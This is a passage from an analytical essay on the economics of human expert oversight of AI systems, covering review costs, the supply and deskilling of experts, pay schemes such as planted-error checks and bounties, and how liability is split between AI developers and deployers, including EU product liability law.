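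The estimate also doesn't depend on how much the system is used. If a system produces 100 outputs a day, 45 minutes allows 27 seconds for each, and if it produces 10,000, the overseer can check only a sample. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they could know little about the cost, because it depends on what kind of oversight counts as meaningful in each case. Most of the experts at their workshop also thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work in AI.

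For some narrow tools, a tenth of a job may still be about right. A radiologist who uses software to mark suspected bleeding would read the scan anyway, so her reading adds no cost, and 195 hours could cover training and monitoring. The Commission similarly describes oversight as a cost that arises for the user "if at all", depending on the use. A company that runs a chatbot has no pharmacist already reading the answers, so it would have to pay for all of the pharmacist's time.

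The Commission's best-known total also excludes oversight. It put the compliance costs and administrative burden for high-risk AI at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, but this covers only suppliers, and users pay for oversight. For a company setting up its first quality management system, the study allows €62,400 a year for one full-time person to maintain it and keep the documentation current, almost ten times what it allows for the person who oversees the AI.

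### If AI takes over the expert's other work

The main objection to the third premise is that AI will also change what experts would otherwise be doing. If AI systems handle most consultations, one more hour of a physician's consulting may be worth 60 instead of 300. In the basic example, catching each error would then have to avert only about 830 in harm instead of 4,170. Overseeing AI could become the best use of her time because AI would do her other work so cheaply.

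An AI good enough to replace an expert's consultations lowers the value of her hour, but it will probably also make fewer errors. If the value of her hour falls to 60 and the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the break-even harm is about 8,330, twice what it was at the start. Oversight becomes more worthwhile only if the value of experts' other work falls faster than the number of errors left for them to find.

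In medicine, there is little sign yet that an extra hour of a doctor's time has lost most of its value. NHS England's waiting list for planned hospital treatment has run to several million cases for years. A doctor who saves an hour with AI can give it to the next person on the list, so her time stays valuable until the list is nearly gone. AI may even make her time more valuable. If software writes her notes, letting her see five patients an hour instead of three, her hour is worth 500, and each error she catches has to avert about 6,940 in harm.

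More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. This could shorten the queues if enough of them no longer needed an appointment, but others will book one because of what they read. The work a chatbot can take over is mostly advice, and many people on a hospital waiting list need an operation.

The evidence from law is mixed. Top billing rates for associates, who rank below partners, are approaching $2,500 an hour and rising faster than partners' rates, according to Law360's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes*. The associate receives only part of that, but the firm loses roughly the full rate when it takes such an associate off a client's case to check an AI's work. Other lawyers have lost their jobs. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts a magazine story about professionals who now train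 AI systems. It introduces Katya, who moved from journalism to content marketing, found that AI had automated much of the work, and answered an advertisement for copywriting jobs that started at $45 an hour.

The objection looks sound for people in Katya's position, since few employers are competing for their old skills. But their time may have become cheap in the very fields where oversight matters least. An error in a marketing email rarely causes thousands of dollars of harm. The objection is stronger for laid-off lawyers, who could check whether a judgment supports an AI's legal argument. A mistake in that work can lose somebody their home. A few personal stories can't show how many such lawyers there are, or whether they know the right area of law.

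Former lawyers can also be paid to grade AI models' answers. One who could earn $100 an hour doing this gives up that amount for each hour she oversees a chatbot instead, so her time has a price even if no law firm would hire her.

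## Whether the supply of experts will keep up

When experts' time is expensive, more people should want to become experts. The case against relying on expert oversight therefore also depends on supply not keeping up with demand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, goes further, presenting a model in which the spread of AI shrinks the supply of people who can check it.

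### Cheap output and expensive checking

The model lines up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The cost of automating work falls as companies add computing power and data, but nothing similar lowers the cost of verifying the output, because experts have a fixed number of hours and gain experience slowly.

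Experience makes an expert quicker, but also more expensive. If someone with twice the experience takes half as long and earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect this premium to make expert checking too expensive in some of the hardest fields.

A company automates a task when that costs less than the human wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the budget it has for it. These two conditions produce four zones.

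| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | A short program with good tests |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | A will with a flaw that stays hidden for decades |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Choosing a company's ten-year strategy |

Suppose 30% of tasks are cheap to automate, 40% are affordable to check, and the two properties are unrelated. Then 12% of tasks are both cheap to automate and affordable to check (the safe zone), and 18% are cheap to automate but too expensive to check (the risky zone). If computing power doubles, the share that is cheap to automate rises to 60%, so the safe zone grows to 24% and the risky zone to 36%.

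The paper calls the first share minus the second the "measurability gap". In this example, it rises from −10 to +20 percentage points. A negative gap does not guarantee safety, since 18% of tasks were already in the risky zone at the start. The paper acknowledges this and treats the gap as a rough gauge.

In the example, people can check 40% of automated work, and more computing power alone doesn't reduce that share. It falls only if automation spreads to tasks that are harder to check, or if experts become scarcer or less experienced. The model's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends heavily on how many experts there are and how experienced they are.

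It also depends on the feedback delay. At the same wage and experience, the formula makes verifying a will whose flaws take thirty years to surface about 11,000 times as expensive as verifying a dose whose effects show within a day, although a lawyer can read the will in an hour. The paper's reason is that the verifier remains responsible the whole time. But the cost of that responsibility also depends on how likely and how large a loss would be, so the model probably puts too many slow tasks in the risky zone.

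### Why companies might skip the checking

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to go beyond the safe zone. In their model, a company sets its checking budget to minimise the total of what it spends on checking and what it has to pay for harm caused by its unchecked output.

Suppose an expert check costs $1 per answer and prevents an average of $2 in harm, a net gain of $1 for society. If the company bears only 5% of that harm, it spends $1 to save $0.10, so it skips the check. It would have to bear half the harm to break even.

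Competition makes this worse. When one company develops better ways of checking AI output, its rivals can copy them without sharing the cost. Buyers often can't tell checked output from unchecked, so they choose the cheaper product. Companies can also have AI do the checking, which the paper warns would create false confidence.

This argument is standard economics and persuasive, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the harm companies bear. That share also affects the supply of experts, because few people will spend years training for work that nobody pays for.

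### Two ways the supply could shrink

Catalini and colleagues call the first mechanism the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI takes over the routine work first. In the simple version of the model, experience changes each year by

routine work + simulated practice − loss rate × current experience.

Average experience settles where yearly gains equal yearly losses, at (routine work + simulated practice) / loss rate. Suppose the members of a profession do an average of 1,000 hours of routine work a year and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 10,000 hours. If AI takes over half of the routine work, their experience falls slowly towards 5,000 hours, and the cost of each check rises towards double at the same wage. After five years they would still have about 8,000 hours. An extra 500 hours of simulated practice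 a year would prevent the decline.

The paper proves that this follows from the equation, but the equation is an assumption. In it, time spent checking AI adds no experience, even for a pharmacist who looks up doses all day to check a chatbot. If the 500 hours that AI freed went into checking, and an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of routine work, experience would settle at 7,500 hours instead of 5,000. The model also takes wages as given, so it leaves out the main reason to expect supply to recover, which is that a shortage of experts could raise their pay and draw more people in.

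With a fixed wage, checking costs more when experts have less experience. But if the premium on expertise makes pay rise faster than experience, the same formula implies that checking costs less when experts have less experience. Catalini and colleagues suggest that scarcity could still push wages up, but they don't estimate by how much.

The other mechanism is called the "Codifier's Curse". When an expert corrects an AI's answer, the correction becomes training data that makes later corrections less necessary. Experts as a group might do better to keep their knowledge to themselves, but an expert who refuses the work loses the fee to a colleague who accepts it, and the AI learns anyway.

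Tens of thousands of experts sell their knowledge through Mercor, but this doesn't mean there will be too few overseers. If a chatbot learns enough from pharmacists to stop making errors about doses, it needs fewer pharmacists to check it. A shortage would arise only if falling pay drove pharmacists away while the chatbot still made errors that only they could catch. The paper leaves this mechanism out of its core model and presents no data showing such a shortage.

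### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best evidence on the Missing Junior Loop comes from US payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%.

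The details fit the mechanism well. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. This helps the supply of overseers today but could hurt it later if juniors no longer get the practice.

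Whether AI caused the gap is less clear, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that it did. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education requirements. Some of it opened before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research that attributes the problem to remote work, on the grounds that it weakens the incentive to hire young people. However, the ADP gap remains after adjusting for remote work, and it has widened since July 2025, when it was 15%.

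Studies from other countries also find trouble with hiring, but differ on the cause. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

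In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. They couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, demographic change and trade tensions. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada finds that the risk of unemployment has risen more in highly exposed jobs, mainly because people from those jobs take longer to find work, but it measures the rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

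*Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites an earlier version of the Stanford study as direct evidence of the Missing Junior Loop. The study is direct evidence about hiring, but none of these studies measured whether young people are learning less. It also provides little evidence about some of the experts who matter most for oversight, because few Americans have qualified as lawyers or physicians by 25. The gap mostly concerns other jobs, such as software development and customer service. The concern is serious for software, because a developer whom no firm hired at 24 in 2026 won't be a senior reviewer in the mid-2030s unless they learn the trade some other way.

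### Whether professionals lose skill by using AI

The supply of good overseers could also shrink without anyone leaving their profession if professionals who rely on AI get worse at working without it, because an overseer needs to be able to see what the AI missed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

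Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points is statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. But the researchers didn't assign examinations to the two periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect might explain part of the fall. The review found no other direct study of skill loss among clinicians.

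A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

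| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for which doctor performed each examination, the researchers found that this group kept almost none of the gain once the AI was removed.

The two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade after the AI is removed. Such a recovery would not help much with oversight, because an overseer keeps working with the AI.

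The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval extends to a detection rate of roughly 23% after AI, a fall of about five points from 28.3%. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, but the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss.

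Spotting polyps on a moving image is also very different from judging a chatbot's legal argument. The colonoscopy evidence makes skill loss among experienced professionals plausible, but it can't establish how common such loss is in other work.

### Where more experts could come from

Higher pay is the obvious way to attract more experts. TD Economics reports that in the United States and Canada, young people's wages are growing faster in roles where AI complements the worker, including in healthcare, than in other roles. This may draw some young people into fields that supply overseers, although the ADP data show little change in base pay so far. Higher pay for oversight would also at first move existing experts out of other work, since new ones take years to train.

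Professionals who lose their jobs to AI could start checking sooner. The payroll data suggest that this group is small, because firms are mostly declining to hire beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff. A law graduate whom no firm has hired may be available but lacks the experience that makes a lawyer useful as an overseer. Experienced professionals will also need to keep their knowledge current, because laws and medical treatments change.

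AI could also speed up training. A trainee pharmacist could practise on a thousand chatbot answers with known errors, including some so rare that she might not see them in ten years of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* relies heavily on such practice to replace the lost entry-level work and predicts that it will be far more efficient than traditional education, but offers no measurements to support this. The paper also notes that if a simulation captures a task perfectly, AI can learn the task from it too. Simulated practice can therefore teach people what is already known, but it can't prepare them for problems that nobody has thought to simulate.

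A junior lawyer earns a salary while learning from routine contracts because clients pay for that work. No client pays for a simulated contract, so the trainee, the employer or the state also has to cover the cost of simulated training.

The direct evidence on learning with AI is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection got better results in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. The inexperienced doctors in the larger Norwegian trial showed no clear lasting benefit. In both studies the AI pointed out polyps during real examinations, so neither tested a tutor or simulator designed to teach.

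### Training time and the growth of AI output

After college, an American physician spends four years at medical school and at least three in residency. If medical schools doubled their intake tomorrow, the first extra physicians would finish in about seven years. Because physicians work for about 35 years, each extra class would then add around 3% to the workforce.

The number of weekly ChatGPT users has grown by roughly 50% a year since mid-2025. If each user sends as many messages as before, ChatGPT's output grows by 3% about every four weeks. The number of users can't grow at that rate for long, because the world's population is limited, but agents that work for hours on one request could keep output growing after user growth slows. No plausible expansion of medical training could match this growth in output.

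Training for a narrower job takes less time. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors need to perform several hundred colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate. If learning to check children's doses takes a similar number of practice cases, a pharmacy technician could work through them in a few weeks. The technician would catch the errors covered in training but would still need a pharmacist for the rest.

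Sampling audits need far fewer people, but the number rises as developers cover more fields and release more model versions. Suppose a developer releases four versions a year and audits each in 200 fields. To find failures that occur once in 1,000 outputs, experts do 3,000 ten-minute reviews per field for each version. This takes 400,000 hours a year, the work of about 300 full-time experts. Finding failures that occur once in 100,000 outputs would take about 30,000 experts.

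A large developer could hire 300 experts today without medical schools having to train more doctors. Hiring 30,000 would be much harder, especially if several developers tried at once, and the smallest specialties may have too few people at any salary.

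## Paying people, or making them liable, for careful checking

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that they will check anything. A pharmacist who looks up a dose before approving a chatbot's answer leaves the same record as one who approves it at a glance. If the chatbot is right 999 times in 1,000, the two pharmacists will also have almost the same results after a month, so their employer can't easily tell which one checks.

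Software can record some signs of effort, such as how long an answer stayed on the screen and whether the reviewer opened the patient's file. But a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and an experienced pharmacist may need only ten seconds to check a familiar dose. If an employer rewards long reviews, reviewers will take longer but may not check more carefully.

### Why a capable expert might not check

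Skipping the check can be a reasonable choice for the person who makes it. In a model from *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person can accept an AI's answer or work the problem out herself. She earns a reward if the result is right and pays a penalty if it is wrong, and working it out costs her effort. She accepts the AI's answer when

AI's accuracy ≥ her own accuracy − effort cost / (reward + penalty).

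Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 10 and the effort costs 1. The last term is then 1/20, or five percentage points. A pharmacist who would be right 98% of the time on her own therefore accepts the answers of any AI that is right at least 93% of the time, even if she knows she is more accurate. Raising the penalty to 190 would shrink the gap to half a percentage point.

Recruiters behaved much like this in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, which Collins recounts in *Human-AI collaboration*. Those with a better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a worse AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and critical, and they improved with practice. In the theoretical model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), effort also falls as the AI becomes more capable, and it drops to zero above a threshold. If the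 AI is unreliable, the lost effort can outweigh what the AI contributes.

### Paying for right answers

An employer could try to restore the effort by paying for results. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and let *e* be the probability that the overseer catches an error, which depends on how hard she tries. Her effort costs her *e*²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − *p* + *pe*. If the company pays her *R* for each right answer, her expected gain is

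*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate *Rp* and her costs at the rate *e*. She does best when these rates are equal, so to get effort *e* the company has to pay *R* = *e*/*p*. The table shows what it costs to have her catch half of the errors (*e* = 0.5).

| AI error rate | Pay per right answer | Her average pay per answer | What she would earn with no effort |
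|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

The units are arbitrary. If she values this much effort at $1 per answer, one unit is worth $8, and the pay per right answer rises from $40 to $4,000. Her effort adds only 0.25 units to her average pay in every row. The rest of her pay is for answers the AI would have got right without her.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might rationally respond by limiting or delaying its use of AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because people watch it more closely.

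The formula shows how the last option could make sense, though it sounds perverse. Suppose the pay stays at 5 per right answer. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the overseer chooses *e* = 1 and catches every error. If the AI's error rate falls to 10%, she catches only half of the errors, and 5% of the final answers are wrong. At a 1% error rate she catches one error in twenty, and 0.95% are wrong. Both of the better AIs therefore lead to worse final answers than the AI that is wrong 20% of the time. But no real overseer catches everything, and a company that can get an AI with a 0.1% error rate will usually do better to use it unchecked than to go back to a poor one.

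Paying for careful checking costs less when the overseer can recognise which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the overall error rate is 0.1%, but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the answers, such as those about children's doses. The error rate within that tenth is 1%, so the company has to pay 50 per right answer there and nothing elsewhere. That averages about 5 per answer overall, compared with 500 if the errors were spread evenly.

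Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no pay rule can solve the problem if it depends only on which of the overseer's final answers are right. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the expected pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit. The theorem covers random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. However, it guarantees only slow growth. For people who don't mind risk, pay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. This logarithm triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the pay needed under a simple pay-per-right-answer rule grows a hundredfold.

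The proof also assumes that a single pay rule must work at every error rate. A company that knows the error rate can do better by paying for large batches. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for each batch of 1,000 answers with no mistakes would also lead the overseer to catch half of the errors. She would earn it about 61% of the time, so it would cost about 0.5 per answer. But the company could pay the bonus only after establishing that all 1,000 answers were right, and it hired the overseer to do that checking.

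### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose mixing sentinel tasks, each of which contains a known AI error, into the overseer's ordinary work and paying her a bonus for each one she corrects. The company already knows the right answers to these tasks because it planted the errors itself.

Let *s* be the share of tasks with a planted error and *b* the bonus. Her expected gain is *sbe* − *e*²/2, so she chooses *e* = *sb*, which no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. She can't tell which answers contain planted errors, so she has to check them all with the same care.

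If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is 10, for instance, she catches half of the errors. Her expected bonus per task is *s* × *b* × *e*, which equals *e*², or 0.25. On the earlier scale that is $2 per task, whether the AI gets one answer in ten wrong or one in a thousand. The company also pays her basic wage and the cost of making the planted errors, and she spends a twentieth of her time on tasks that help no customer.

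Rare errors remain expensive to find even with sentinel tasks. The same 0.25 yields about one real error caught per 20 answers when the AI's error rate is 10%, but only one per 2,000 when it is 0.1%, so the bonus cost per real error caught rises from $40 to $4,000.

The company can also use planted errors to measure how well the overseer does. If she corrects 60 out of 100, her catch rate for such errors is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. Green wants organisations to have this kind of evidence before they rely on human oversight.

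Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations, using data from an American post-election survey and from protein research. The scheme reduced the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% with the survey data and 70% with the protein data. It still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort. But these reviewers followed a formula, so we can't tell from the simulations how a pharmacist would respond to the same bonus.

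### What makes planted errors difficult

To plant an error, a company can alter a correct AI answer or reuse a past mistake that somebody has corrected. Past mistakes look natural, but a very accurate AI makes few of them, and a new version of the model may make different ones. Altered answers are easier to produce in quantity but harder to get right. A good pharmacist may reasonably approve a paracetamol dose that is 2% too high, and she will notice a tenfold increase without checking anything. A dose that is correct for the other strength of syrup would be a better planted error.

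The overseer's effort depends on how likely she thinks the answer in front of her is to contain a planted error. In the example with a bonus of 10, if she thinks the chance is 2.5% instead of 5%, she tries half as hard as the company wanted. If she learns to recognise every planted error, she has no financial reason to check anything else.

She also has no financial reason to look for kinds of error that the company never plants. If the company plants only wrong numbers, it rewards her for checking numbers, and she may overlook that the chatbot failed to ask about the child's other medicines.

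The model also assumes that she never spoils a right answer. If her job is only to approve or reject, she could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. To prevent this, the company would have to deduct money for each right answer she rejects, so it would need to include tasks whose answers it knows are right. Otherwise the scheme could worsen the problem seen in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, where most of the lost accuracy came from physicians rejecting good advice.

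Finally, the planted mistake must not reach the parent. This is easy when auditing a sample of old answers. It is manageable when a pharmacist approves each answer before release, because the company can put the correct dose back. In live monitoring, the overseer would have to see the planted error without it affecting what the system does, and few systems allow that.

### Bounties for real errors

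A company could instead offer a bounty for each error an overseer finds and somebody else confirms. With a bounty of *B*, her expected gain is *peB* − *e*²/2, so she chooses *e* = *pB*. The expected cost per answer is *p* × *e* × *B*, which is again *e*².

The theorem doesn't apply to a bounty because a bounty depends on whether the overseer corrected the AI, whereas pay for accuracy depends only on whether the final answer was right. With a bounty, the company no longer pays her when the AI was already right. The table compares the three schemes for an overseer who catches half of the errors.

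| Scheme | Single payment at a 10% error rate | Single payment at a 0.1% error rate | Expected cost per answer at 10% | Expected cost per answer at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per right answer | 5 | 500 | 4.75 | 499.75 |
| Bonus per planted error (5% of tasks) | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bounty per real error | 5 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bounty costs the same on average as the planted errors, but each payment has to grow as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, she earns $4,000 about once in 2,000 answers. At 12 answers an hour, that is once every 167 hours, or about every 28 six-hour working days. Most people would prefer a steadier income, so the company would have to offer more than the formula gives.

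A second expert also has to confirm each error she reports. Among 10,000 answers at this error rate, she would find about five real errors. If she also wrongly flags one right answer in 1,000, she makes about ten false claims. The second expert would need seven and a half hours to examine these 15 claims at half an hour each, compared with more than 800 hours for the original reviews. Confirmation therefore adds little work as long as she flags answers in good faith. But a $4,000 prize gives her a reason to dispute any answer that is open to argument, so the company might need to charge her for rejected claims.

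The great advantage of bounties is that they also reward overseers for finding errors nobody anticipated. A company might do well to combine the two schemes, paying overseers regularly for catching planted errors and offering smaller bounties for unexpected ones.

### From fines to liability

The theorem of Yin and colleagues assumes that an overseer's pay never falls below zero, which rules out fines. If the company could fine her *F* for each error she let through, she would choose *e* = *Fp*. At an error rate of 0.1%, getting her to choose *e* = 0.5 would therefore take a fine of 500, or $4,000. The fines would average only 0.25, or $2, per answer, but few employees would accept a job in which missing one error could cost them $4,000.

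Concern for patients can work like a fine, motivating people less when errors are rare. But a pharmacist who looks up every dose because she was trained to will keep doing so at any error rate. These models leave such people out, so they are probably too pessimistic about how carefully some professions check.

Liability is the legal counterpart of a fine, and it can fall on a company, which can afford to pay much more than an employee. Kretschmer and colleagues propose dividing it between developers and deployers based partly on whether the developer delivers a finished system once or keeps updating it. The division would also depend on whether the data problem that caused the harm arose independently of the system's providers and users or from someone's behaviour, such as an attempt to manipulate the system.

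| Source of the data problem | One-shot deployment | Continuous deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of providers and users | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour, such as manipulation | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of one-shot deployment is a car park system that reads licence plates. If a country changes the design of its plates, the developer has to update the system. If a driver uses a fake plate, the car park's operator bears the loss. Chatbots belong in the right-hand column. If a chatbot performed poorly in a language with little training data, the developer would be liable. If somebody injected biased data, the developer and the company running the chatbot would be liable together. For continuously deployed AI, both would also have to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer couldn't pass that duty to its customers by contract.

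The matrix works well for the car park but less well for the paracetamol answer. If a chatbot lacks data on a new strength of syrup, the developer should fix that data problem, but it isn't clear that a chatbot has a data problem when it has all the facts and fails to ask about the child's other medicines. Somebody would also have to establish which kind of problem caused the harm before a court could use the matrix.

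Liability may also increase the demand for overseers. In the earlier example based on *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a company skipped a worthwhile $1 check because it bore only 5% of the harm. If it bore all the harm, it would hire someone to do the check. Liability would then replace the legal duty to have overseers, but companies would still have a reason to employ them.

### Whether the developer or the user should pay

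*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional deciding whether to follow an AI's recommendation, such as a doctor considering a risky treatment. At a cost, she can check whether the recommendation rests on something the AI made up, although the check may miss it. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the doctor can't see how accurate it is.

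If the doctor is liable, she takes the full harm into account and checks whenever it is worth the effort. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because it bears none of the harm and can't charge more for accuracy that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the doctor may follow the AI carelessly because the developer will pay for the harm. Her carelessness depends on how much a bad outcome would damage her reputation. If the damage would be bad enough, she may even check too much or be too reluctant to choose the risky treatment.

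Whether it is better to make the doctor or the developer liable depends on how accurate the AI already is. In the paper's numerical example, the harm from a bad outcome is 100 times the cost of a check. Its formulas then imply that a liable doctor checks favourable recommendations when the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range she chooses the safe treatment, and above it she follows the AI without checking. Making her liable gives the better overall result until the existing technology is right about 83% of the time. Above that, making the developer liable is better, because the extra accuracy this brings is worth more than her checks.

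These percentages depend on invented values. If the harm were ten times as large, a liable doctor would keep checking until the AI was right about 99.7% of the time. The general pattern, that user liability suits a technology that still needs checking and developer liability one that is already accurate, depends less on those values. In the model, it is efficient to stop checking once errors are rare enough, whereas Yin and colleagues look for ways to keep people checking. Which approach is better depends on how much harm the remaining errors do.

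Better overseers can also make the AI worse. If the developer is liable and knows that doctors will catch most of the AI's errors, it expects to pay less in damages and may invest too little in accuracy.

De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer is liable if the doctor checked, and the doctor is liable if she didn't. This gives her a strong reason to check, and sometimes to check more than is worthwhile. But she would have to prove in court that she checked, and a click on a button marked "reviewed" proves very little. The court, like her employer, can't see how much effort she made.

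Publishing the AI's accuracy would help more. The developer could then charge more for a more accurate system, and making the doctor liable would give both of them the right incentives. But measuring that accuracy also requires experts.

### Recognising the harm and blaming the right person

Liability creates no incentive if nobody recognises the harm. A parent whose child falls ill may never suspect the chatbot's answer, and one who does will need someone with medical training to confirm the suspicion. If only one harmful error in 20 leads to successful compensation, the company pays for about 5% of the harm, which is the share at which it skipped the $1 check. To make up for the uncompensated errors, courts would have to award 20 times the actual harm in each successful claim.

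Even so, liability needs far fewer expert hours than review. The earlier estimate was 430 faulty answers a day among the 43 million ChatGPT answers that might need an expert. If 5% of the faulty answers led to claims, and each claim took 20 hours of expert work, the total would be 430 hours a day. Reviewing all 43 million answers would take 3.6 million hours. This is the best argument for the proposal of Kretschmer and colleagues, provided that money can make up for the harm. Money can't make up for a child's death, so in that case liability has to deter the harm before it happens.

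Liability can also fall on someone who could not have prevented the harm. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that the last company in contact with the user may lack the knowledge, technology or power to fix the problem. The warning applies even more to individual overseers. If an employer gives a pharmacist 27 seconds per answer, no fine will make her catch an error that takes five minutes to find. She can reject everything, demand higher pay or resign. If she stays, she bears the strain of being held responsible for her employer's staffing decisions.

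Liability should therefore fall on whoever decides how much time the overseer gets and whether she can stop an answer. That may be the doctor herself if she runs her own practice, but for a salaried reviewer it is the employer. If the reviewer were liable instead, a company could protect itself from lawsuits by hiring someone to take the blame, which is close to what Green fears.

### EU liability law in December 2026

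When Kretschmer and colleagues wrote their paper, the EU was preparing two directives on liability. Only one of them became law.

The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* shows that the preamble treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

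Several countries are likely to miss the deadline. Germany, Finland and Czechia were among the countries that had published draft laws by June 2026, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Austria's justice ministry published its draft only on 23 October, and Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) lists no government bill since the consultation ended on 12 November. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, written around the summer, found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

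Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Developers update chatbots often, so chatbots may not stay exempt for long.

The directive holds companies liable rather than overseers. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* defines economic operators as manufacturers, providers of related services, authorised representatives, importers, fulfilment services and distributors. A pharmacist who approves a chatbot's answers is none of these, though she may be liable under national negligence rules. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes.

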